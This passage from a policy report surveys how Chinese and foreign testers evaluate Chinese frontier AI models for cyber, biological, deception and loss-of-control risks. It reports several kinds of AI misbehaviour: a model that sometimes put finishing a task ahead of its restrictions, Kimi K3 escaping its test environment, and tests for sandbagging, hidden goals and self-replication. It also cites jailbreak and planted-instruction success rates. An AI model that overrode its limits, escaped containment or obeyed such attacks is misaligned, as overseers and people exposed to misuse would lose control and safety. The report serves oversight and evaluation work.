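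Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied these zones to 18 models. Eight were Chinese, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the other ten came from Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Risk area | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Finding a hidden file on a server; going from a software flaw to a working attack without help | No model crossed the yellow line |
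| Biology and chemistry | Correcting laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge; willingness to refuse | Most models possibly in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose in a test | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
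| Uncontrolled AI research | Pursuing a hidden goal while seeming to follow the assigned one | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying its own weights and software to other machines unsupervised | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Fraud by several agents working together | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The researchers did notice that newer models had lower safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

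These are full dangerous-capability evaluations, and they cover more kinds of risk than the US government's cyber benchmark. They are weakest on biology and chemistry. The laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and it wrote that it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment to say more. Its three biology and chemistry experiments tested the models' own answers. To measure how much a model helps a novice, testers would have to watch people work with and without it.

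The choice of models also limits the results. The laboratory tested models that were already available before 10 July 2025, so a red result would have come too late to recall the 13 with open weights. The American models included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were small or fast versions rather than their makers' strongest models. None of the 18 models was the laboratory's own, and it could not have forced DeepSeek or Alibaba to suspend anything.

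A lack of test methods does not seem to be the problem. The laboratory used Inspect, open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute, for some of its general capability tests. Test methods spread easily between countries, and a Chinese ministry that wanted to use them would find people in Shanghai who already know how.

The reassuring cyber result soon became outdated. CSIS cites a British finding from May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. If that length doubled every four months, it would have grown sixteenfold between July 2025 and November 2026.

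The laboratory has since updated its tests in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), dated 15 February. It used more complex cyber scenarios, measured how well models persuade other models, studied agents that go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, and tested ways to reduce the risks. This version covers five risk areas and no longer includes biology and chemistry, although the laboratory had wanted to assess them more deeply. The laboratory may have lacked the specialists or preferred to keep hazardous results private, but both explanations are guesses.

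Researchers from the laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also built PACEbench, a more realistic hacking test with several connected computers and working defences. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*, they tested seven frontier models with it in 2025. The models managed some simple break-ins, did much worse on larger networks and never got past a real defence such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks. That conclusion is also out of date after the break-ins of summer 2026, but the test could be rerun on newer models.

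### Concordia AI's monitoring and its work with Z.AI

Concordia AI tries to keep evaluation results current by testing models repeatedly. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* says that developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks, while one-off outside tests can't track changes over time. In late 2025, Concordia AI launched a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covering models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform tests for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI calls it the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

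A second version followed at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. By 12 August, Concordia AI was reporting in *AI Safety in China* that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These findings are much more worrying than the Shanghai laboratory's from a year earlier, though the two are not directly comparable because an index and a zone measure different things. It is odd that Concordia AI, a social enterprise, provides the most regular public monitoring of severe AI risks in China, rather than a ministry's institute.

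In November 2026 Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI published a companion framework for models with open weights, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the problem that many safety procedures assume the developer still controls the model after release, but developers lose that control once the weights are public.

They propose a wider margin of safety before release. They keep the red and yellow lines from the second version of the Shanghai framework, which cover cyber offence, biological threats, manipulation and loss of control, but want lower thresholds for further action on open-weight models because there will be no later safeguards to reduce the risk. They also consider how resilient society is. For example, a cyber ability may be tolerable only where hospitals update their software promptly.

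This reasoning is sound, and it matters that Z.AI, which publishes large models, helped write it. However, the framework is voluntary, and Z.AI has an interest in how strict such rules become. Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control out of their list of risks that openness makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that openness worsens it. That is debatable, because if an agent built on a hosted model started copying itself, the developer could cut off its access to the model, but nobody could do this if the agent used a copy of an open model on a stranger's computer.

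### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT, the MIIT institute, is the closest thing China has to a regular state tester. It launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part.

CAICT's most relevant test covered 15 open coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.AI and two from DeepSeek. It released the assessments in July 2025 and the full results that November. CAICT tested the models for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malicious software. It rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable.

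*AI Safety in China #24* also gives detailed figures, which are more alarming than the ratings. People without expertise got functional attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40 per cent of advanced attempts to get round their safeguards, and resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

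CAICT checked both whether the model refused and whether its code worked, so the test gave some evidence of capability. It is a limited test of hacking, though, because writing attack code is much easier than breaking into a defended network and moving through it. The models were already open, so the two high-risk ratings could do little more than warn users and embarrass developers.

Jeffrey Ding (2026), in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, praises some of CAICT's tests but points out that most of the reported results are anonymous. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell which models did badly. For instance, CAICT reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content 200 per cent more often under attack, but it did not name the model, so the result would be of little use to a power company choosing one.

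Much of CAICT's other testing concerns reliability and content. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found sensitive material in 6 per cent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 and called this a new type of content-security risk. Ding's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* reports that all 15 models in CAICT's hallucination test made things up more than 10 per cent of the time. This work is hard to follow, even for a specialist who translates it. Ding once concluded that CAICT was narrowing its benchmark to hallucinations, but later corrected himself because he had missed the coding tests.

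CAICT's priorities help to explain what it tests. Its November 2025 safety report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control is a medium to low priority because CAICT considered it unlikely in the near term, though extremely severe. This method favours problems that are already common and can keep a severe risk low on the list until something goes wrong. The sandbox escapes of 2026 suggest that CAICT should reassess its estimate of the likelihood.

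The same report by CAICT, the main state tester, does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Concordia AI's analysts found this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance. Three days after the report came out, the State Council's information office published an arms control white paper that described the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals as increasingly prominent.

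In the preface to *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (CAICT, 2026), published in January 2026, CAICT acknowledged that testing has become more difficult. It also wrote that AI risks take more complex forms than older cybersecurity risks and that defences are still at an exploratory stage.

It invited companies to register for a new round of tests in 2026, with testing in June and July and certificates afterwards. The programme again included coding models, as well as smartphones, development platforms and how autonomously AI can write code. No results were known by early December. Companies choose whether to enter, so a developer with a worrying model can stay out. CAISI also relies on developers volunteering, but its agreements cover models before release.

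### The benchmark that MIIT's research centre began in July 2026

Another MIIT body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, announced a new safety benchmark on 13 July 2026. Chen reports that the centre considered existing frameworks inadequate and wanted a standard testing platform to help industry comply with the rules. It invited companies and experts to help build the benchmark. Applications were due that Tuesday, apparently the next day. The short deadline suggests that the centre already had partners in mind.

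The plan has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Automated tools would test a model with unusual inputs and heavy workloads, under human oversight. The testers would also try "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

The benchmark is meant to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard behind the CAC's filing procedure. If these are the same risks, the centre was building a better way to check compliance with existing content rules, not a test of whether a model can attack a power grid. This is an inference from the numbers, but the six dimensions also suggest it, because none of them is a dangerous capability, although jailbreak testing would show how easily someone could gain access to one.

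By early December, no finished benchmark or results were publicly known. The centre may still be building the benchmark or using it privately, and five months is not long for such a project. There is no evidence that MIIT cancelled it.

Other MIIT institutes also test AI, but mostly in ordinary business use. Researchers at the ministry's electronics reliability institute developed a method that assesses a large model's risks from its safeguards, the kinds of data it handles and its role in a business. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried it in the electricity sector in *基于业务场景的大模型安全风险评估体系研究*. A grid company could use this method to decide whether to allow a model in its control room, but not to find out whether an attacker could use the same model to break into its systems from outside.

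### Institutes that publish less about severe risks

CNCERT, the computer emergency centre under the CAC, has relevant skills because it deals with real attacks on Chinese networks. It released the Safety Governance Framework with TC260, and Sheehan and Singer describe that project as a joint effort by government-linked technical bodies, universities and companies. This shows that CNCERT can bring in expertise on severe risks, but the centre is not publicly known to have tested a model for them.

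Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, has done substantial safety evaluations, as have CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory. They say the three bodies test for risks ranging from outputs that might harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, and that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. This account is weaker evidence than a published test with named models and scores.

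Zeng Yi, a scientist who has warned the UN Security Council about AI, leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which serves the municipality. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., February 2026) presents a benchmark from the institute for frontier risks. Eighteen of the paper's 21 authors belong to a single Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory that Zeng's research group runs, so the institute seems to draw more on an existing academic team than on a large staff of its own.

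Zeng also co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), with contributors from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and MiniMax. They examined public information on 24 countries through August 2026 and found that most were better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation. For risks that could be widespread and irreversible, they recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting thresholds in advance. The CAC organises the conference, so its officials can easily hear this advice, but the report does not represent official policy.

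Another testing centre opened in Beijing's Mentougou district on 1 March 2026. According to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026), it will test data and AI security, assess risks and help develop standards. The district hopes it will support the local AI industry. Many Chinese centres have "AI security" in their names, but the name alone is poor evidence that a centre can test a model for biological risks.

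Private firms are also starting to evaluate models. In November 2026 the safety company Fangcun AI published an assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that the model was much safer than its predecessors but sometimes prioritized finishing a task over the restrictions on it. Fangcun named the model it tested, which CAICT often does not do. Fangcun also hopes to develop products in this area, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to such problems.

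The bodies linked to state security publish the least. Foreign cybersecurity researchers have long linked the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center to the Ministry of State Security. Concordia AI reports in *AI Safety in China #26* that Hou Yuanwei of this centre is a vice-chair of an AI standards group that first met on 31 March 2026. The other vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group and called at its first meeting for work to anticipate frontier risks.

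So the people with the best public tests do meet those with the best knowledge of real attacks. The evaluation centre and CNCERT also helped to draft TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a general guide to using AI securely. Its 22 named drafting organisations include two banks and several ministries' data centres but no biological or nuclear laboratory. A guide to everyday applications would hardly need such a laboratory, but a standard for testing frontier models would, so seeing some on a future list of drafters might be a sign of progress.

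### Why China built a network and not an agency

China has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), but the government did not set it up to test models. It grew out of several years of lobbying by scientists and policy advisers. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, trace the idea to the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes.

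At a conference of the Beijing Academy in June 2024, several Chinese panellists spoke in favour of founding a Chinese AI safety institute. The following month, the Party's Central Committee adopted the goal of an AI safety supervision system. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then began setting up their own institutions, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. In September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations with a name for the institute very close to the one eventually chosen. The resulting association debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris.

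Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai laboratory, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another MIIT institute. The last is a surprising member because it has done little on AI safety, but Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests. Tsinghua is at the centre of the network, which uses the university's address and telephone number. The network's best-known figures are the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Zeng, and the former diplomat Fu Ying appears closely connected to it.

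With a network, the government did not have to choose between rival institutes, pay for a new agency or give anyone authority over developers when it wanted faster growth. It could also point to Canada, France and India, which had spread the role across existing organisations. In Chinese, the body is called a research network and its name puts "development" before "safety", while the English name puts "safety" first.

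Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and that, unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test frontier models itself, although some of its members did. Its later public activity fits this description. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes a meeting that the association organised in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 to discuss evaluation, standards and cooperation. Such meetings may help members agree on methods, but they don't give the association a laboratory, a right to see unreleased models or authority over CAICT.

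If a foreign institute warns CnAISDA about a dangerous ability in a Chinese model, the association can pass on the warning and ask a member to check it. The member can decline, because each member keeps its own management and priorities.

### What is documented, missing and possibly secret

The table sets the public evidence as of early December 2026 against the needs described at the start.

| Need | What the public record documents | What it does not document |
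|---|---|---|
| Cyber specialists | Tests by the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT; CNCERT's work on real attacks | State security's tests of frontier models |
| Biology and chemistry specialists | Tests by the Shanghai laboratory; Concordia AI's monitoring | Government trials that measure how much a model helps people |
| Nuclear specialists | Questions in academic benchmarks | Tests by cleared weapons experts |
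| Early access, with and without safeguards | Test accounts for the CAC's filing | State access to unreleased models without safeguards |
| Secure facilities | General AI security testing centres | An isolated site for testing hacking agents |
| Computing power | Enough to test 18 models in 2025 | A reserve for government testing |
| Mandate | Pass marks for content | Authority to set a limit on dangerous capabilities |

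The entry on nuclear specialists is based on SALAD-Bench, a set of safety questions by Chinese scientists that includes some on radiological and nuclear threats. It is a start, but it cannot replace classified testing like that of the US nuclear security agency. China has weapons scientists, but the public record does not connect them with AI testing.

Whether American chip restrictions limit safety testing in China is disputed. People whom Asia Society's analysts met in Shanghai in July 2026 argued that the restrictions leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. The argument is plausible, but Chinese companies have a reason to make it because they want the restrictions lifted. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Asia Society also found that these companies generally treat safety as compliance. If so, they might use extra chips to train better models unless a regulator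 required more testing.

The lack of a mandate is easier to establish, because a binding duty on companies would normally appear in a published rule. In September 2026, TC260 replaced version 2.0 of its Safety Governance Framework with a third version. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the latest framework includes warnings about models that deceive evaluators or hide their abilities, but no mandatory duties linked to capability. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, in an interview summarised by Jeffrey Ding, says that Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They rely mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

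Some Chinese scholars want to fill this gap. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed giving the State Council legal power to suspend the development or deployment of an AI technology in extreme cases, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. He admits that China's lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law. Under his proposal, the State Council would still need someone to tell it that a model had become dangerous enough to justify suspension.

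Secret testing could fill several of the other gaps. According to Sheehan, the Ministry of State Security already takes part in tests related to software vulnerabilities, and an intelligence service with that interest has good reason to test Chinese models as well. The armed forces may also test them. This is a reasonable suspicion, not evidence of a working programme. The lack of published results doesn't rule one out, since the NSA doesn't publish its results either.

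Open weights would make such secret testing easy, because any government laboratory could remove a published model's safeguards and test it without telling anyone. Testing a model before release would normally require the developer's cooperation, so at least a few people at the company would know.

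## What outsiders find, from foreign tests and disclosure audits

Open weights also let foreign governments test Chinese models, and the American and British institutes have published some of their findings. Their reports measure what the models could do around the time of their public release. Audits of the developers' publications measure how much the companies disclose about safety testing. No foreign tester or auditor has seen what a Chinese developer sends to the CAC.

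### American tests of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI

The Commerce Department's centre published all of its reports on Chinese models under its old name, CAISI. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best. The gap in safeguards was much wider. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by attackers.

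Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 40 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the same as DeepSeek V3.1 and far below GPT-5's 73.5 per cent. On a second hacking test, CVE-Bench, it scored 50.5 per cent, compared with 65.6 per cent for GPT-5. CAISI also found that the model agreed with Communist Party talking points about 26 per cent of the time in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and hardly at all in Spanish or Arabic. A developer that prepared its model for a Chinese content test and cared less about other languages would probably produce a pattern like this, although Chinese training data could have the same effect.

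CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It combined nine benchmarks into one score using a method from school testing, in which a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. CAISI reported ability on a scale where every 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

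DeepSeek's own figures put V4 only about two months behind. V4 did well on public tests, scoring 90 per cent on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, compared with 96 for GPT-5.5. But on PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, it scored 44 per cent, compared with 78 for GPT-5.5. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which is a good reason to trust the private test more. But outsiders can't inspect PortBench, so they have to take CAISI's word that it is fair.

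Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out on 16 June. Its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability matched that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it.

In the same report, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on a browser component and stated no bad purpose. This matters for the Chinese filing procedure, because the model could easily have passed a question-and-answer test like the one in China's national standard. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and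 in more detail, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

In its comparison of safeguards, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without extra filters, but tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get. This is a fair way to assess the risk from attackers, who can run GLM-5.2's weights in the same way. It is less fair as a test of Z.AI's public service in China, which is what the CAC checks and which may well have its own filters.

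### British measurements of the lag

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and uses two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, ranging from problems for a technically minded novice to ones that need ten years' experience. The other, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

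For each Chinese model, the testers look for an American model with similar results and count the months between the two releases.

| Chinese model | Tester and measure | Closest American match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, separate cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
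| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber ability | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, separate cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI's main estimate is a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the separate tasks because it has fewer networks. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates the open models, since it did not try hard to maximize their performance. Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again.

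A model can be only a few months behind and still be much weaker. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. CAISI ran ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the April jump.

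If they do, defenders have a few months to find and fix weaknesses with the strongest closed models before anyone can download a similar model. Price also matters. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could afford about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's.

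### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were due

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK and US governments published their joint test results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment is a rare public example of a government, in this case two foreign ones, testing a Chinese frontier model before the irreversible step of releasing its weights.

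Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 per cent. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in CAISI's report earlier that month, so a gap of two or three points between reports means little. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most cyber-capable models did so in 20 tasks on average.

On the simulated network, the model got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did nothing to stop it. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it a way in. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder. One success in ten attempts is also compatible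 with a true success rate of anything from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

When Kimi K3 escaped its British test environment in August, it did not try to breach other companies' websites, according to Ding and Anderson.

These results are already old, because Z.AI, Tencent and Moonshot have since released newer models. Tencent and Moonshot say they reduced the hacking abilities of their new models, but as of early December, no foreign government was known to have published a check of that claim. Both July reports came out despite the June halt to CAISI's publications, which evidently had exceptions.

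The best public evidence on a newer model comes from a competitor, Anthropic. Willison (2026) quotes its report that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 per cent of trials on 100 hacking tasks, against 6 per cent for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own restricted model. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. If Anthropic ran each task once, the difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is two tasks. Anthropic has an interest in raising alarm about open Chinese models, but a company doesn't usually gain by reporting that a rival's free product is nearly as good as its own.

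### How far to trust a competitor's government

When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The president's AI action plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and to look for "malign foreign influence" from what it calls adversary AI. The main risk is that this political pressure affects what the testers choose to measure, which models they compare and which findings they present first, though it doesn't mean that they invented any numbers.

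The centre's record on this is fairly good. It committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 before seeing the results, and it publishes enough about its method for others to check parts of it. It has also reported results unfavourable to American AI. By May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35 per cent less to use than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance.

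The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap between the two countries widening, whereas an index by the private firm Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady. The two measures combine different tests, and CAISI weights five fields equally, so a large deficit in abstract reasoning counts as much as near-equality in mathematics. AISI found a narrowing gap, but only for hacking. The estimate that China is eight months behind therefore applies only to one model on one set of tests.

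CAISI and AISI agree most closely on GLM-5.2. Each found its hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6, using largely different tasks. This is the best-supported finding in this group of reports, but AISI isn't fully neutral, since it tests models jointly with CAISI and belongs to an allied government. Results for the same models from a Chinese institute would be a better check if they named the models, but CAICT mostly leaves the names out.

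### What 857 releases came with

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed what nine Chinese developers published about their own safety tests for 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis found model-specific safety results for 31 releases (3.6 per cent), nine of which (1.1 per cent of the total) had results available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

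Those figures don't account for 13 releases, and the press reports contain no explanation. The 13 may be borderline cases. Even if all of them counted as disclosures, the share would rise only to about 5 per cent.

The Arabic news site Arab48 reports that the researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A statement that the company had tested the model for safety did not count, but a single toxicity score did, so the 31 are not necessarily all thorough evaluations.

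The disclosure rate depends heavily on how one counts minor models. SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship's result to its other sizes and versions. If a developer released one large model and seven smaller versions of it, but published a full safety report on only the large one, the audit would record a disclosure rate of 12.5 per cent. Counting only the most capable model would give a rate of 100 per cent.

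Excluding the 116 research models in the sample raises the disclosure rate only from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent (31 of 741). The rate would exceed half only if fewer than 62 of the 857 releases were important and all 31 disclosures were among them. That would be about seven important models for each of the nine companies since 2021, which is not an unreasonable number. The 3.6 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how Chinese companies treat their flagship models. SemiAnalysis warns against using its figures to rank the companies, because they name and divide their models differently.

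Another of its findings is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Small variants can't dilute this finding because it concerns only the strongest models. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is consistent with it. Z.AI published coding scores for the model but no results for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

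### Unpublished tests

Many of the 813 models must have been through content tests, with results held by a provincial office, because their developers had to file before launching a public chatbot.

Developers may do more than that in private. DeepSeek says in a general document that it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests, but Arab48 notes that this doesn't count as a disclosure because nobody can connect it to a particular model. When DeepSeek released version 3.2 in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* complained that the company did not appear to have done any safety testing before release, but acknowledged that it might have done so without telling anyone. That caveat is right, but the complaint is still partly fair, because when a company tests an open-weight model in private, everyone who might be harmed by the model's misuse has to trust the company.

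The audit also covers only the developers' own documents, so it would miss a test by the Shanghai laboratory or CAICT unless the developer chose to include it in the model card.

### An index that grades both countries

SemiAnalysis gave no figures for American developers, so the 3.6 per cent cannot be compared with an American figure. The best-known American companies publish long safety reports with some major launches, but they also release small and updated versions, and nobody knows what share of those would pass the same test.

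The AI Safety Index, from a US nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, applies the same criteria to companies in both countries. An expert panel grades them on their risk assessments, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for existential safety, governance and sharing of information. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that none of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition got a B. Anthropic came first, just ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all got grades in the D range, with Alibaba lowest at D-minus, and none of them had a public safety framework.

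The panel credited China's binding rules on content labels and incident reporting, along with its voluntary national standards, with giving Chinese companies a firmer baseline than their Western counterparts on some measures. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025, so the grades are more than a year old. Z.AI has since helped to write a risk framework for open-weight models, but this does not commit it to following the framework.

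The index relies a good deal on what companies publish, so it partly measures the same lack of disclosure that SemiAnalysis did. A Chinese company that tested thoroughly but reported only to the regulator would still score badly. Publishing a lot also doesn't settle who has the authority to make decisions. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises OpenAI's external testing but recommends removing its leaders' power to overrule the company's safety advisory group. It also recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before doing so widely, and that Google DeepMind clarify who has the authority to decide.

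### Why the rules produce so little disclosure

Chinese developers can comply with the rules without publishing anything about safety. The filing goes to officials, and SemiAnalysis notes that no binding rule requires frontier developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do. Asia Society says Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance. A company that does so will rarely volunteer a document that no regulator asked for and that a competitor or foreign government might use against it. Coding scores attract customers, so developers probably publish them for that reason, without being required to.

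Chinese companies' poor disclosure is good evidence of a gap in China's rules. It is much weaker evidence that the models are dangerous or the companies careless, and it doesn't show what the CAC or the Ministry of State Security knows. American disclosure is also limited evidence about rules, because the leading American laboratories were publishing safety reports before California required any.

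The gap matters less for open-weight models than for closed ones. After release, a foreign institute can download an open-weight model and run the tests itself, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. For Alibaba's latest Qwen, whose weights Alibaba has not released, outside testers have only the access that the company chooses to sell them.

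## Who decided in actual releases, from case histories

Case histories are the best public evidence of who decides whether a developer releases a worrying model on its planned date. They are much fuller for the United States, where developers posted timelines, officials talked to reporters and one official testified before Congress. The public evidence on China's 2026 releases is mostly one news report by Ding and Anderson, plus some remarks by Matt Sheehan on a podcast.

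### China's first approvals

Chinese companies held back new models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the generative AI rules and worked through the first applications, according to Sheehan in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. He says the approvals were essentially licences then and have since become more like registration.

This is the clearest case in either country of a regulator delaying a whole industry's models before launch. Developers submitted their models, the CAC decided, and the public did not see the results. But part of the delay was unrelated to any particular model, because officials were still writing the rules. Sheehan doesn't name a company or a model, so his account can't show whether the CAC rejected any.

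Testing could still be slow a year later. *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* (The Decoder, July 2024), which relays the Financial Times, cites an employee of a Hangzhou AI company who said it took months of trial and error. Many questions concerned political topics and Xi Jinping, and companies had to update their lists of sensitive keywords and questions every week. A Fudan University laboratory gave ByteDance's chatbot a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4o 7.1 per cent. GPT-4o's low score probably means the test had more to do with Chinese content rules than with hacking or biology.

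### MiniMax's malicious-code safeguards

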